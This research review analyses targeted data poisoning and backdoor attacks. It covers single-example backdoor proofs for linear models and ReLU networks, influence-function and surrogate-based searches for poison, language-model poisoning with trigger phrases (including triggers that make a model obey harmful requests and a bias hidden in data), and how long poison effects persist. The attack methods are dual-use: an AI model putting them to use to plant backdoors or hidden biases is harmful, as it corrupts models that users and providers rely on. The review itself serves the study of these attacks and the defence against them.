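The direction is random because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given input, so the clean examples hardly affect the model's score for the poison example. Let $\tau$ be a limit on the cosine of the angle between the poison example and any clean example, where a cosine of 0 means a right angle.

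To prove that the model must learn the poison example, suppose that training has finished and the poison example's score is still below 1. It is then still pulling on the weights. Taking the inner product of each pull with $x_p$ puts them all on the same scale. The poison example contributes $Cr^2$. The clean examples can oppose it with at most $Cn\tau Rr$, even if all of them pull the opposite way at the steepest angle allowed, and the pull towards zero adds less than 1. At the end of training the pulls have to balance, which is impossible if

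$$C r^2 > 1 + C n \tau R r$$

Solving for $r$ gives the theorem's condition:

$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

A poison example longer than this always ends up with a score of at least 1. The trigger then adds at least $B$ to the score of any input. Since no clean input scores below $-B$, the total score cannot be negative, and the model outputs +1.

With realistic numbers, the required length is enormous. Take 1,000 training examples of 784 numbers each, the size of an MNIST digit, and let $R$ and $C$ both be 1. The cosine between a random direction and a given input is typically about $1/\sqrt{784}$, or 0.036. Setting $\tau$ to 0.18, five times as much, gives a probability of over 99.9% that no clean example exceeds the limit. Then $n\tau R$ is 180, and

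$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(180 + \sqrt{32{,}400 + 4}\right) \approx 180$$

The poison example has to be about 180 times as long as the longest honest one, which is impossible for an ordinary greyscale picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a completely white picture of 784 pixels has a length of 28, and an honest picture with just one white pixel has a length of at least 1, so the poison example could be at most 28 times as long.

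Most of that length is needed only in the worst case, which rarely occurs, where all 1,000 clean examples oppose the poison example as strongly as they can. If their pulls had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and their typical total would be about 1.1 instead of 180. A poison example of length 1.7 would then be enough. This is only a rough estimate, because real examples are not independent of each other. Along a direction in which the clean data have no component, $\tau$ is zero and the condition simplifies to $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$, or $r > 1$ here.

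Linear regression requires a longer poison example, because under squared loss the example's gradient shrinks as the prediction approaches its label. With the same figures, outputs between −1 and 1, and an allowed error of 0.1, the corresponding bound is about 3,600. The attacker also has to query the finished model to learn how strong the trigger must be, because the goal is now a specific number rather than just a positive score.

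### From linear models to networks

Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to networks of ReLU layers, which replace negative values with zero. They track how the lengths of inputs and the angles between them change from layer to layer, because the neural tangent kernel depends on both. By their formula, the angles shrink with depth, so two inputs that start at right angles have a cosine of about 0.32 after one wide random layer and 0.49 after two. The poison example therefore becomes more similar to the clean ones in deeper layers, and the proof has to account for the clean examples counteracting its effect more strongly.

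The theorem also assumes very wide layers, weights that stay close to their random starting values, and training in infinitely small steps. The networks have no biases, the constants that most practical networks add at each unit. The trigger depends on this. Without biases, doubling an input doubles the output, so for any multiple $\alpha$ of the poison example

$$f(x + \alpha x_p) = \alpha\, f\!\left(x_p + \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)$$

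When $\alpha$ is large, $x/\alpha$ is tiny and the output is close to $\alpha f(x_p)$, which is positive because the network has learned the poison example. To choose $\alpha$, the attacker also needs to know how quickly the output can change near $x_p$. The equation does not hold for networks with biases, so the proof does not apply to them.

### What happened on seven datasets

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on public datasets. They trained each model with one poison example and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

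| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Numbers per example | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | spam or not, from word counts | about 2,000 | 57 | linear classifier |
| Phishing | phishing website or not | about 5,000 | 30 | linear classifier |
| MNIST | odd or even digit | 1,000 | 784 | ReLU network |
| CIFAR-10 | vehicle or animal | 50,000 | 3,072 | ReLU network |
| Covertype | odd or even type of forest cover | about 50,000 | 54 | ReLU network |
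| Parkinsons | motor impairment, from voice recordings | about 2,000 | 19 | linear regression |
| Abalone | age of a shellfish, from its measurements | about 2,000 | 8 | linear regression |

On the classification tasks, the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to every test input that carried the trigger. In regression, the attack was less accurate when the attacker could not query the model, though he could still come close by using the test labels in place of the model's predictions.

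The poison examples could be much shorter than the theorem requires. On Spambase, CIFAR-10 and Parkinsons, they were no longer than the longest honest example. The networks were of modest size, with three hidden layers for MNIST and Covertype and five for CIFAR-10, so the attack does not seem to need extreme width. However, they were plain networks without biases, not the convolutional or transformer models that a commercial service would probably train.

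A short poison example can still look strange. About half the entries in a random direction are negative, but a raw word count never is, so a spammer who can only send emails might be unable to submit such an example. The triggers could also be large. On CIFAR-10 the trigger was about four times as long as the longest honest picture, so a picture that carries it is mostly trigger, though on Spambase the trigger fell within the range of honest lengths. Peinemann and colleagues deliberately left open whether a service could detect any of this.

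On inputs without the trigger, the poisoned models showed at most a modest drop in performance. This helps an attacker avoid detection, but it also limits what the attack can do. A loan applicant could add the trigger to his own application, if the form leaves room for it, but he could not use this backdoor to get a rival's application rejected, because the rival's data would not contain the trigger.

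The word "mislabelled" doesn't quite fit this attack either. A random string of numbers is neither a vehicle nor an animal, so the label +1 is no more wrong for it than −1.

### Some targets are much easier than others

A success rate averaged over many targets can hide large differences between them. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, trying to get the network to classify each one as each of the nine other classes. They trained the network from scratch eight times for each of the 900 combinations of photograph and class. Their attacker knew the data, the type of network and the training method, and altered 500 pictures, or 1% of the training data, without changing any labels.

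The average success rate was 78.94%. In 58.67% of the combinations the attack worked in all eight runs, but in 17.44% it worked less than 40% of the time.

Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets would resist the attack. They trained clean networks from 100 different random starts and recorded how often the networks labelled each photograph correctly throughout training. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the aeroplanes they classified most consistently, and 93.83% of the time on the least consistent ones. Confidence at the end of training was a poor predictor. The finished model recognised two groups of aeroplanes with near certainty, but the attack succeeded 46.8% of the time on one group and 90.5% of the time on the other.

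Some targets were easy because the clean model already gave the wrong class. This happened in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of photograph and wrong class, which Xu and colleagues removed from one of their later comparisons. Their measure also failed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where the least consistent photographs were often the hardest to attack. They suspect their networks had not learned that dataset well enough.

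The differences between targets grew as the number of poison pictures fell. With 500 poison pictures, the attack succeeded on 96.3% of attempts against the most consistently classified dogs and 98.8% against the least consistent. With 50 pictures, the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%. Xu and colleagues did not test the attack with only one picture, and two groups of dogs are too few to extrapolate from. Still, the trend suggests that an attacker with very few examples depends heavily on having an easy target, and an attacker who cares about one particular input can't choose an easier one.

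### How few labels have to change

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, asked how few labels someone like a hired labeller would need to change to make a linear classifier misclassify a chosen target. In a set of about 1,400 handwritten digits, they found a "0" that could be misclassified as a "4" after changing the labels of two examples, both also zeros.

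Most targets needed more than two changes. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, meaning no known method does it quickly for every large dataset, so Gupta and colleagues calculated a number of changes that is certainly enough and a number that is certainly necessary. The sufficient number averaged about 11 on the digits, and on the other 14 datasets the averages ranged from 38 changes among 1,335 letters to 4,256 among 18,000 tweets. The necessary number averaged less than one on 11 of the 15 datasets, so the calculation does not rule out that a single change would be enough for many targets.

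In these counts, Gupta and colleagues treat a set of label changes as sufficient if some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and also misclassifies the target, but training may well find a different classifier. When they changed the labels and retrained, the target digits ended up in the wanted class only 17% of the time. The digit dataset had the lowest counts, but its label changes were also the least reliable.

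The counts can also be too high. On noisy data, no linear classifier fits every label even before an attack, so the total includes changes that only remove noise. On a set of 6,920 sentences from film reviews, an older method that uses knowledge of the classifier found an average of 67 changes, compared with 1,758 for Gupta and colleagues' method. The older method's smaller sets of changes worked less often after retraining, 61% of the time compared with 99%.

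Neither method shows that changing one label reliably reverses a prediction. A labeller who handled one of the few influential examples might be able to reverse the prediction for an easy target, but would first have to recognise that example among thousands.

### Counting poison in language models

In recent experiments on language models, the smallest numbers of poison examples are still in the hundreds. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents through the training text. Each poison document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack required no knowledge of the model or the other documents, only a way to add poison documents to the training data.

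Models of every size trained on 250 poison documents learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up a far smaller share of its data, 0.00016% of its tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Souly and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends on the number of poison documents rather than their share of the data. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

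They also found that attacks needed more poison documents when many of them were in the same batch. They tentatively suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poison before it learns the behaviour. If so, a document that a model reads once is at a disadvantage both because it is only one example and because it supplies only one training step. Whether a model can learn a new text from one example also depends partly on how long the effect lasts.

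Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got a different result with another kind of attack, described in *Phantom Transfer*. They had a language model with a hidden bias in favour of a subject such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism answer ordinary requests, and then removed the answers that mentioned that subject. Other models that they fine-tuned on the remaining answers acquired the same bias. In a post about this work, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, they report that 2,000 poison examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, and conclude that the share of poison examples matters rather than their number.

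That comparison alone doesn't show which theory is right. Both mixtures contained 40% poison, and 2,000 examples might already have been enough for the full effect. If so, doubling them would change nothing under either theory.

A reader commenting on the post suggested a plausible way to reconcile the two findings. Souly and colleagues' trigger was a rare phrase that never appeared in the clean text, so training on that text didn't push the model to unlearn the response. A general fondness affects answers to all sorts of requests, so every clean example pushes against it. If this is right, a single example is more likely to work when the attacker wants a response to something unusual than when he wants to change how a model behaves in general.

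Peinemann and colleagues cite three studies in which an attack needed only one planted document, with success rates between 28% and 100%. Those attacks targeted retrieval, where a system looks up documents to answer a question, so they changed neither the training data nor the model's weights.

### Tests on live services

The positive results for one poison example come from models that the researchers trained themselves, on data they chose, with the poison example certain to be in the training set. None of the experiments above sent just one poison example to a live training service. Peinemann and colleagues used only public datasets and no live systems. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through its public API, but they used many poison examples and a private copy of the model that they controlled. Researchers have also attacked a classifier trained with Google's AutoML, again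 with many altered pictures.

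## How attackers find the inputs with the most influence

Some attacks need no search. The attacker can submit a mislabelled copy of the target, or use a random direction, as Peinemann and colleagues did for their backdoor. In most other cases he has to search for a good input, because he can't set the label, the example must look harmless, or a plain mislabelled copy is too weak. How well he can search depends on what he knows.

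### What the attacker knows

An attacker with full knowledge has the training data, the weights and the training settings, so he can compute any example's gradient and retrain the model to check whether a candidate input works. Biggio and colleagues assumed this level of knowledge in their attack on a support vector machine. Customers of a hosted service rarely know this much.

An attacker who cannot see inside the hosted model can train a local stand-in, called a surrogate model. He uses his full knowledge of the surrogate to search for a poison example and hopes that it also works on the hosted model, a property known as transfer. Building the surrogate may require little inside information. Guo and Liu, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, assume that the attacker knows only the task and the list of labels.

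The least informed attacker can see only the service's outputs. He can record the output on the target, submit a candidate example, wait for the next training run and check the output again. None of the search methods described below relies on such comparisons alone.

### Influence functions

An attacker with full knowledge could rank candidate inputs by training the model once with each, but 50,000 candidates would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the results of all these runs from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

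Let $\hat w$ be the weights at the end of training, $n$ the number of training examples, $L(z; w)$ the loss on an example $z$, and $t$ the target with its correct label. Since training has finished, the average gradient over the training data is zero. Giving one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in that average makes it nonzero, and the weights shift until it is zero again.

How far they shift depends on how quickly the average gradient changes as the weights move. The Hessian $H$ records this. It is a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss, with one entry for every pair of weights. For a small $\epsilon$, the gradients balance when

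$$\epsilon\,\nabla_w L(z;\hat w) + H\,\Delta w = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta w = -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla_w L(z;\hat w)$$

where $\Delta w$ is the shift in the weights and $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian. Taking the inner product with the target's loss gradient gives the change in the target's loss per unit of extra weight:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,t) = -\nabla_w L(t;\hat w)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_w L(z;\hat w)$$

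Adding one new example corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/n$, so it changes the target's loss by about $\mathcal{I}(z,t)/n$. A large positive value means the example makes the model worse on the target. Replacing the gradient of the target's loss with the gradient of the model's output on the target gives an estimate of the change in output. The result closely resembles the earlier formula for a single training step, with the inverse Hessian in place of the learning rate.

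A small linear regression shows what the inverse Hessian adds. The honest data are 50 copies of $(1, 0.1)$ and 50 of $(1, -0.1)$, all labelled 1, and weights of $(1, 0)$ fit them perfectly. The second number in each input is small, so the Hessian's entry is only 0.01 for the second weight, compared with 1 for the first, and the mixed entries are zero. The target is the input $(1, 1)$, for which the model outputs 1.

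The attacker compares two poison examples, $(1, 0)$ labelled 0 and $(0, 1)$ labelled −1. Both have length 1 and a residual of 1. The formula predicts that $(1, 0)$ will lower the target's output by 0.01 and that $(0, 1)$ will lower it by 1, because changing the second weight adds little error on the clean data. Retraining on all 101 examples gives drops of about 0.01 and 0.5.

The estimate identifies the right example but overstates its effect by a factor of two, because the formula treats the poison example's residual as fixed, but the residual shrinks as the model fits the example. This error is largest for examples with unusually strong effects, which are the ones an attacker wants.

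For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never write it out. They approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the target's gradient, only once per target. They then score each candidate by taking the inner product of that result and the candidate's gradient.

The same calculation can help an attacker design an example. Differentiating the estimate with respect to a training picture's pixels shows which small changes would raise the target's loss fastest. To assess a label change, the attacker can compare the example's gradient under the correct label with its gradient under a wrong one. Koh and Liang note that their approximation covers label changes, but they tested it only on attacks that altered pixels.

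### One altered photograph

For that test, Koh and Liang trained only the last layer of a network on 1,800 photographs, a set-up much like that of Shafahi and colleagues' later experiment on dogs and fish. The network classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. For each correct prediction, they tried to reverse it by altering one training photograph without changing its label. They adjusted the photograph's pixels over 100 rounds and retrained the last layer after each one.

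The attack succeeded on 335 of the 591 photographs, or 57%. With two altered training photographs it succeeded on 77%, and with ten it succeeded on all but one.

Ambiguous or mislabelled training photographs were the most effective ones to alter, because the model already had a high loss on them. A tiny change to one photograph that showed both a dog and a fish reversed the model's predictions on 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's dog, so a single example can affect a group of related targets.

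The attacker in these tests had full knowledge and could retrain the model at will. Each altered photograph also had to have the same 8-bit version as the original, so the alterations were too small for an ordinary image file to store. An attacker using standard image files would have to make larger changes.

### Simulating training on a surrogate

Influence functions describe small changes around a finished model, but a network trained from random weights changes a great deal during training. Later methods therefore simulate part of the training. The attacker has to choose poison so that when the service fits weights to the data, poison included, those weights give the wrong answer on the target. Solving this exactly would mean working through a whole training run for every adjustment to the pixels.

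Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, simulate only two training steps at a time:

$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta \nabla_w L(D \cup P;\, w_0), \qquad w_2 = w_1 - \eta \nabla_w L(D \cup P;\, w_1)$$

$$P_{\text{new}} = P - \beta\, \nabla_P L_{\text{adv}}(t;\, w_2)$$

Here $P$ is the set of poison pictures, $D$ is the rest of the data, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ sets the size of the pixel changes. The loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the model puts the target in the attacker's chosen class. Because $w_2$ depends on the poison pictures through both steps, the attacker can use the chain rule to compute how each pixel affects the later prediction. Huang and colleagues kept the changes small and the labels correct.

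Poison pictures made with one surrogate network worked on that network at that point in its training but failed on new networks. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, and restarted each one from new random weights when its training ended. Making 500 poison pictures took about six hours on one graphics processor.

New networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the 50,000 training pictures poisoned, put the target in the chosen class in 40–90% of runs, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. The success rate dropped most as the poisoned share fell from 1% to 0.1%.

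They add that even one altered dog image "can occasionally poison" a network called ResNet20, which is the closest they come to the one-example claim. But Xu and colleagues' experiments showed that clean networks can also misclassify a target by chance. Occasional successes can be attributed to the poison only if they happen more often than these chance errors in clean networks.

The attack needed far fewer poison pictures when the attacker knew the starting weights. About 25 were then enough for every attack to succeed, even though training could change every layer. Shafahi and colleagues had needed twice as many for a lower success rate.

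How well the poison pictures transferred between architectures depended on the surrogate network used to make them. Pictures made on ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, but those made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. An attacker who can't find out the service's architecture would therefore benefit from using a surrogate whose pictures work on many architectures.

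Guo and Liu's attacker builds the surrogate differently, by downloading a public model for a similar task and training it to give the target the wrong label. He then makes a picture that looks like an ordinary member of the wrong class but has features close to the target's. He also makes sure that the retrained surrogate assigns the picture to the wrong class with near certainty. He uses the mislabelled target only on his computer, and sends the service the new picture, which a human labeller would label as he wants.

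Guo and Liu report close to 100% success, even with surrogates that were worse classifiers than the model under attack. They give an intuitive explanation but no proof. It assumes that the hosted model and the surrogate extract much the same features from a picture, which is plausible if both were trained on similar photographs but harder to rely on for an unusual task.

### The test on Google's AutoML

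Huang and colleagues also tested their poison pictures on Google Cloud's AutoML, which in 2020 hid the network's architecture and training settings from customers. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog pictures they had altered using ResNet20, then checked whether the finished model classified a particular bird picture as a dog. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten bird pictures.

With 0.5% of the data poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded, and the models' accuracy on other pictures hardly changed. This shows that poison made on a surrogate model can affect a commercial service whose workings the attacker can't see. However, the attack used 250 poisoned pictures out of 50,000, and with only 20 models, a success rate near 15% comes from only a few successes.

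The researchers also poisoned their own models, so nobody else used the results. Google has changed its AutoML products since 2020, and the test doesn't show how the same pictures would affect a model the service trains today.

### Editing pictures already in the dataset

A more recent attack, *Infusion*, returns to influence functions. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker can edit a small part of the training data and has full access to a surrogate model. They first trained a small network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for ten epochs. For each target and chosen class, they estimated which 100 training pictures had the most useful influence, altered those pictures' pixels, and repeated the last epoch.

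In all 2,000 experiments the chosen class became more likely, by 23 percentage points on average. The share of experiments in which the network predicted that class rose from 10% to 37%. The share started at 10% because the experiments covered all ten classes for each target, including the one the network already predicted. Excluding those cases, the edits changed 547 of 1,800 predictions, or about 30%.

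Rosser and colleagues also tried the simple attack that Shafahi and colleagues had mentioned but not tested. They replaced the single most influential training picture with a copy of the target under the wrong label. Across 50 experiments, this raised the wrong class's probability much less than the 100 edits did. Replacing all 100 pictures with mislabelled copies generally raised it more than the edits.

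The single copy had little chance to affect the network, though, because the network trained for only one more epoch and so used the copy in only one step, in a batch of 16. The comparison doesn't measure what the same copy would do over many epochs.

The edits transferred weakly between two architectures, and better in one direction than the other. For some pairs of classes, they raised the wrong class's probability by 20 to 50 percentage points on the other architecture, but for many they did little. The edits also had less effect when Rosser and colleagues repeated more of the training, as expected, since the method estimates small shifts around a nearly finished model.

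The results for language were weaker still. In one test, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learned Caesar ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Editing 100 examples made a wrong shift more likely, but the model still gave the right one a high probability. The edits also changed the numbers that represent characters inside the network, and someone who contributes only text can't change those directly.

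A second test used real text edits on a model with 8 million weights, trained on 2.12 million short stories. The edits were meant to make the model predict one animal where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". After edits to 100 stories, the model gave the intended animal a higher probability than the correct one at an average of only 0.1% of positions.

Rosser and colleagues found that the attack worked best at amplifying behaviour a model had already learned. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, notes that the attack changed behaviour reliably only in image models.

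### Searching with only the service's answers

An attacker without a surrogate would have to test candidates on the service itself. Each candidate would need at least one training run, because the attacker has no other way to learn what training on it would do. Testing 1,000 candidates would take at least 1,000 runs, plus one without any of them for comparison.

One run per candidate is enough only if the effect is much larger than the random variation between runs. Suppose that the probability the model gives the target varies by about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation) between runs on identical data, and that the best candidate shifts it by 2 points. A single comparison can't reveal that shift. Averaging 100 runs per candidate reduces the random error to 0.5 points, a quarter of the effect. A lower standard would be risky, since chance alone would push about one of the 1,000 candidates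 past three times the error. The search now takes 100,000 runs, plus at least 100 without any candidate.

If the best candidate instead shifted the probability by 50 percentage points, one run per candidate would be enough. Such candidates may be extremely rare, since Nguyen and colleagues could seldom distinguish an ordinary photograph's influence from noise. Results also vary for carefully designed poison, which is why Huang and colleagues trained six networks with different random starts for each target. The search is harder when a service returns only a label, because most changes in probability don't change the label.

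The attacker could try to use fewer training runs by submitting candidates in groups and then working out the effect of each one. This works if the effects add up, but duplicates can hide each other's influence, and two weak examples may have an effect only when combined. A thousand candidates form 499,500 pairs, so testing every combination is impractical.

All this assumes the attacker has a private copy that he can retrain from the same starting point. He can't repeat a run on a shared model, because other people's submissions change between versions and the model may already have trained on his earlier candidates. Even if every version were a clean test, 100,000 runs would take 57 years at one every five hours, the pace Cursor described for its coding model.

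### Can influence estimates be trusted?

A surrogate helps the attacker only if the influence estimates made on it are accurate. Influence functions assume that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Deep networks usually meet neither condition. Koh and Liang corrected for this by adding a constant to the Hessian. With this correction, the predicted and actual effects of removing a training example had a correlation of 0.86 in a network of only 2,616 weights.

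Influence is harder to estimate in larger networks. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed random sets of 1% of the training pictures from CIFAR-10, retrained, and compared the results with the estimates from earlier methods. The correlation was about 0.25 for the best of them. On Gemma-2B, an open language model, those methods did no better than guessing. This is also a problem for defenders, because leading estimators often fail to trace a model's odd behaviour back to the poison that caused it, according to *Delta-Influence*.

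Ilyas and Engstrom's method works backwards through every step of the actual training run to compute exactly how the target's loss depends on each example's weight. The correlation rose to 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. For one target, the calculation takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on the method to handle many targets together.

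The method needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and its accuracy declines as more examples are removed. Its success also depends on fixing the random starting weights and the order of the batches. Let $f$ be the model's output on the target and $\hat f$ the prediction of it. Averaged over random training runs, the squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

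A better method can reduce the error about the average run, but no knowledge of the data reduces the variation between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate that variation by studying one run whose random choices they control. A provider could do the same, but an outsider can't choose or see the random numbers that a hosted service uses.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested the method's limits by training language models of 86 and 152 million weights on web text and arithmetic and scoring blocks of 512 tokens. Over a full training run of the smaller model, the correlation with retraining results was only 0.17 to 0.22, close to chance. Over 100-step segments of the larger model's training, it was between 0.86 and 0.99.

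The rankings of individual blocks did not hold when Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser; the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. But the same kinds of data mattered across runs. Worked examples and bare arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the data overall. An attacker could thus use a surrogate to learn what kind of example to send, but not which individual example would work best.

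Methods for estimating influence disagree partly because they measure different quantities. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model simple enough for influence to be computed exactly. Ranking examples by their effect on the target's loss gave a clearly different order from ranking them by their effect on the score of a single class. Estimates based on the inverse Hessian were almost unrelated to the effects of one training step. An attacker who wants to reverse a decision can therefore calculate influence accurately but still choose the wrong example by measuring the wrong quantity.

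Methods that need little compute look good in some studies and useless in others, which may be because finding a relevant type of data is easier than predicting the effect of removing particular blocks of it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept Influence* that simple first-order approximations match or beat standard influence functions at finding the data behind unwanted behaviour, and run over 20 times faster. But in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, comparing gradients at a single point in training gave results that had almost no correlation with those of retraining.

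An attacker can use inaccurate influence estimates as long as their ranking leads him to an input that works. According to work reviewed in *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023), estimates for groups of examples can rank the groups usefully even when the predicted sizes of their effects are wrong. In Rosser and colleagues' experiments, random changes of the same size as their edits had almost no effect, and choosing the training pictures at random made the attack much weaker. Their estimates were evidently useful, but they spread the risk of error over 100 pictures, which an attacker with one submission can't do.

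The estimates are most dependable when a service trains only a last layer on top of a public network. Training that layer with the usual loss is a convex problem, so different runs on the same data reach nearly the same weights if they continue long enough, and influence functions work as they should in theory. Shafahi and colleagues' attack with a single poison picture also worked every time in this setting.

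## How long the effect of one example lasts

The effect of one example can be permanent in three senses. The example may stay in the dataset, so the model learns it again every time the service retrains it. Its effect may survive in the weights while the service trains the model on other data. Or the effect may last only because nobody reverses it. An attacker needs just one of these, but evidence for one is little evidence for the others.

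If a provider keeps every submission and trains each new version from scratch on the whole collection, the new model learns the mislabelled example again through ordinary training, even though it has none of the old weights. Changing the architecture wouldn't remove the example either, though poison designed for one network may work less well on another. Honest submissions also accumulate, and some may contradict the mislabelled one. A provider that keeps no submissions and only updates the same weights trains on the example once, so any lasting effect has to be in the weights.

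An effect that took very little to produce can still last if nobody reverses it. A customer's tuned model, for example, keeps its faults because nobody trains it further.

### Recovery in the linear model

Later training can repair only part of the damage, as the earlier linear example shows. One step on a wrong label had moved the weights from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, -0.4)$ and the output on the probe $(1, 1)$ from 1 to 0.4. Suppose the service then trains only on the input $(1, 0)$ with the label 1, still at a learning rate of 0.1. The model initially predicts 0.8, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the first weight approaches 1. The second weight stays at $-0.4$ because the second number in the input is zero. The output on the probe therefore approaches 0.6, and more training on this input will not return it to 1.

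Persistence is the share of the original influence that remains:

$$\text{persistence after } k \text{ steps} = \frac{I_k(z, x)}{I_0(z, x)}$$

Here $I_0$ is the poison example's influence on the probe right after the model trains on it, and $I_k$ is its influence after $k$ more steps on other data. The influence starts at −0.6 and ends at −0.4, so two-thirds of it is permanent.

The probe's output stays positive throughout, so the decision never changes. But the larger input $(3, 6)$ with the label −1 had moved the weights to $(-0.2, -2.4)$. The same later training brings them to $(1, -2.4)$, where the probe's output is −1.4, so in this small model one step on one example permanently reverses a decision.

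If the later data contain the probe itself, labelled 1, the effect of the smaller attack fades quickly. The probe's kernel with itself is 2, so each step at a learning rate of 0.1 removes a fifth of the remaining error. After $k$ steps the error is $0.6 \times 0.8^k$, which falls below 0.01 after 19 steps.

Even after the probe has recovered, the model has not returned to its old state, and its weights end up near $(1.1, -0.1)$. The attack raised the output for the input $(1, -1)$ from 1 to 1.2, and it remains 1.2 after the probe recovers. Training on both $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ would restore the original weights, because the two inputs together correct errors in every direction.

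Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes the part of the change that later training data can't correct. Suppose it shrinks each weight by 1% per step while the service trains only on $(1, 0)$. The second weight halves every 69 steps and comes within 0.01 of zero after 368. The first weight settles at about 0.91 instead of 1, as it would without the attack, so the poison example's influence disappears. Weight decay also removes what the network learned from correctly labelled examples, at the same rate, if later data don't reinforce it.

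### How networks forget single examples

Real networks forget some examples while still training on them. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted a forgetting event whenever a network went from classifying a training example correctly to misclassifying it. Networks forgot some examples often and others never, and the same examples tended to be easy or hard to forget across architectures.

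An attacker faces a harder problem once their example is no longer in the training data. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of models, one with some extra examples and one without, then continued training both on ordinary data. At intervals they ran a membership inference attack, a test for whether a model was trained on a given example.

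An experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, added training examples that the network could classify correctly only by memorising them. It then measured the precision of a test for whether an example had been in the training data, where guessing would give 50%. After ten showings in a row, precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70%. After a single showing, it fell below 70% within 200 steps. Small language models forgot strings of random tokens within 10,000 steps, including strings that had appeared up to 100 times in training.

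Examples used just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate also had longer-lasting effects than those used after it, because the later updates were ten times smaller and could undo less of the change.

These tests check for any trace of an example, even one too small to change a decision. When Jagielski and colleagues fixed the order of the batches and gave the tester full knowledge of the training data, the tester could still identify examples from epoch 5 with 97% accuracy after 95 epochs, by replaying the training with and without the example and comparing the results. In that sense almost any example leaves a permanent trace, but the trace is useful to an attacker only if it changes the model's answers.

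For ordinary training with random batches, in the simple case where the model only estimates the average of its data, there is a proven limit on how well anyone can tell which of two examples the model saw first. This limit shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ further steps, and it starts higher for unusual examples.

In a dataset built for the purpose, a single example also had a lasting effect on the result itself. The dataset was used with k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into a fixed number of clusters. The data formed three groups but the algorithm had to make two clusters, so it had to merge two of the groups. One outlier determined which two it merged, and adding more data did not change the outcome. The case did not involve a neural network, but it shows that an early example can push training towards one of several stable solutions, which later data then do not change.

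Large language models are a more realistic test, because they usually train on a stream of new text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into the training text and measured how much better the models did on those questions than on similar ones they had not seen. In a model with 124 million weights, the advantage from seeing a question 144 times disappeared after about 12.5 billion more tokens of training.

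Bordt and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and showed it each question four times. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points, but 87% of that gain was gone after 25,000 more training steps. They had also considered inserting each question only once, but the gain was then often one or two percentage points, within their margin of error, so there was hardly any effect for the model to forget.

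Forgetting depended on new data. When Bordt and colleagues kept reusing the same 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped shrinking and levelled off above zero. A small fine-tuning job that makes many passes over one dataset may therefore never fully forget a poison example. Repetitions spread throughout training also left a stronger effect than repetitions bunched near the end, so the effect of a poison example that stays in the dataset doesn't come only from the model having seen it recently.

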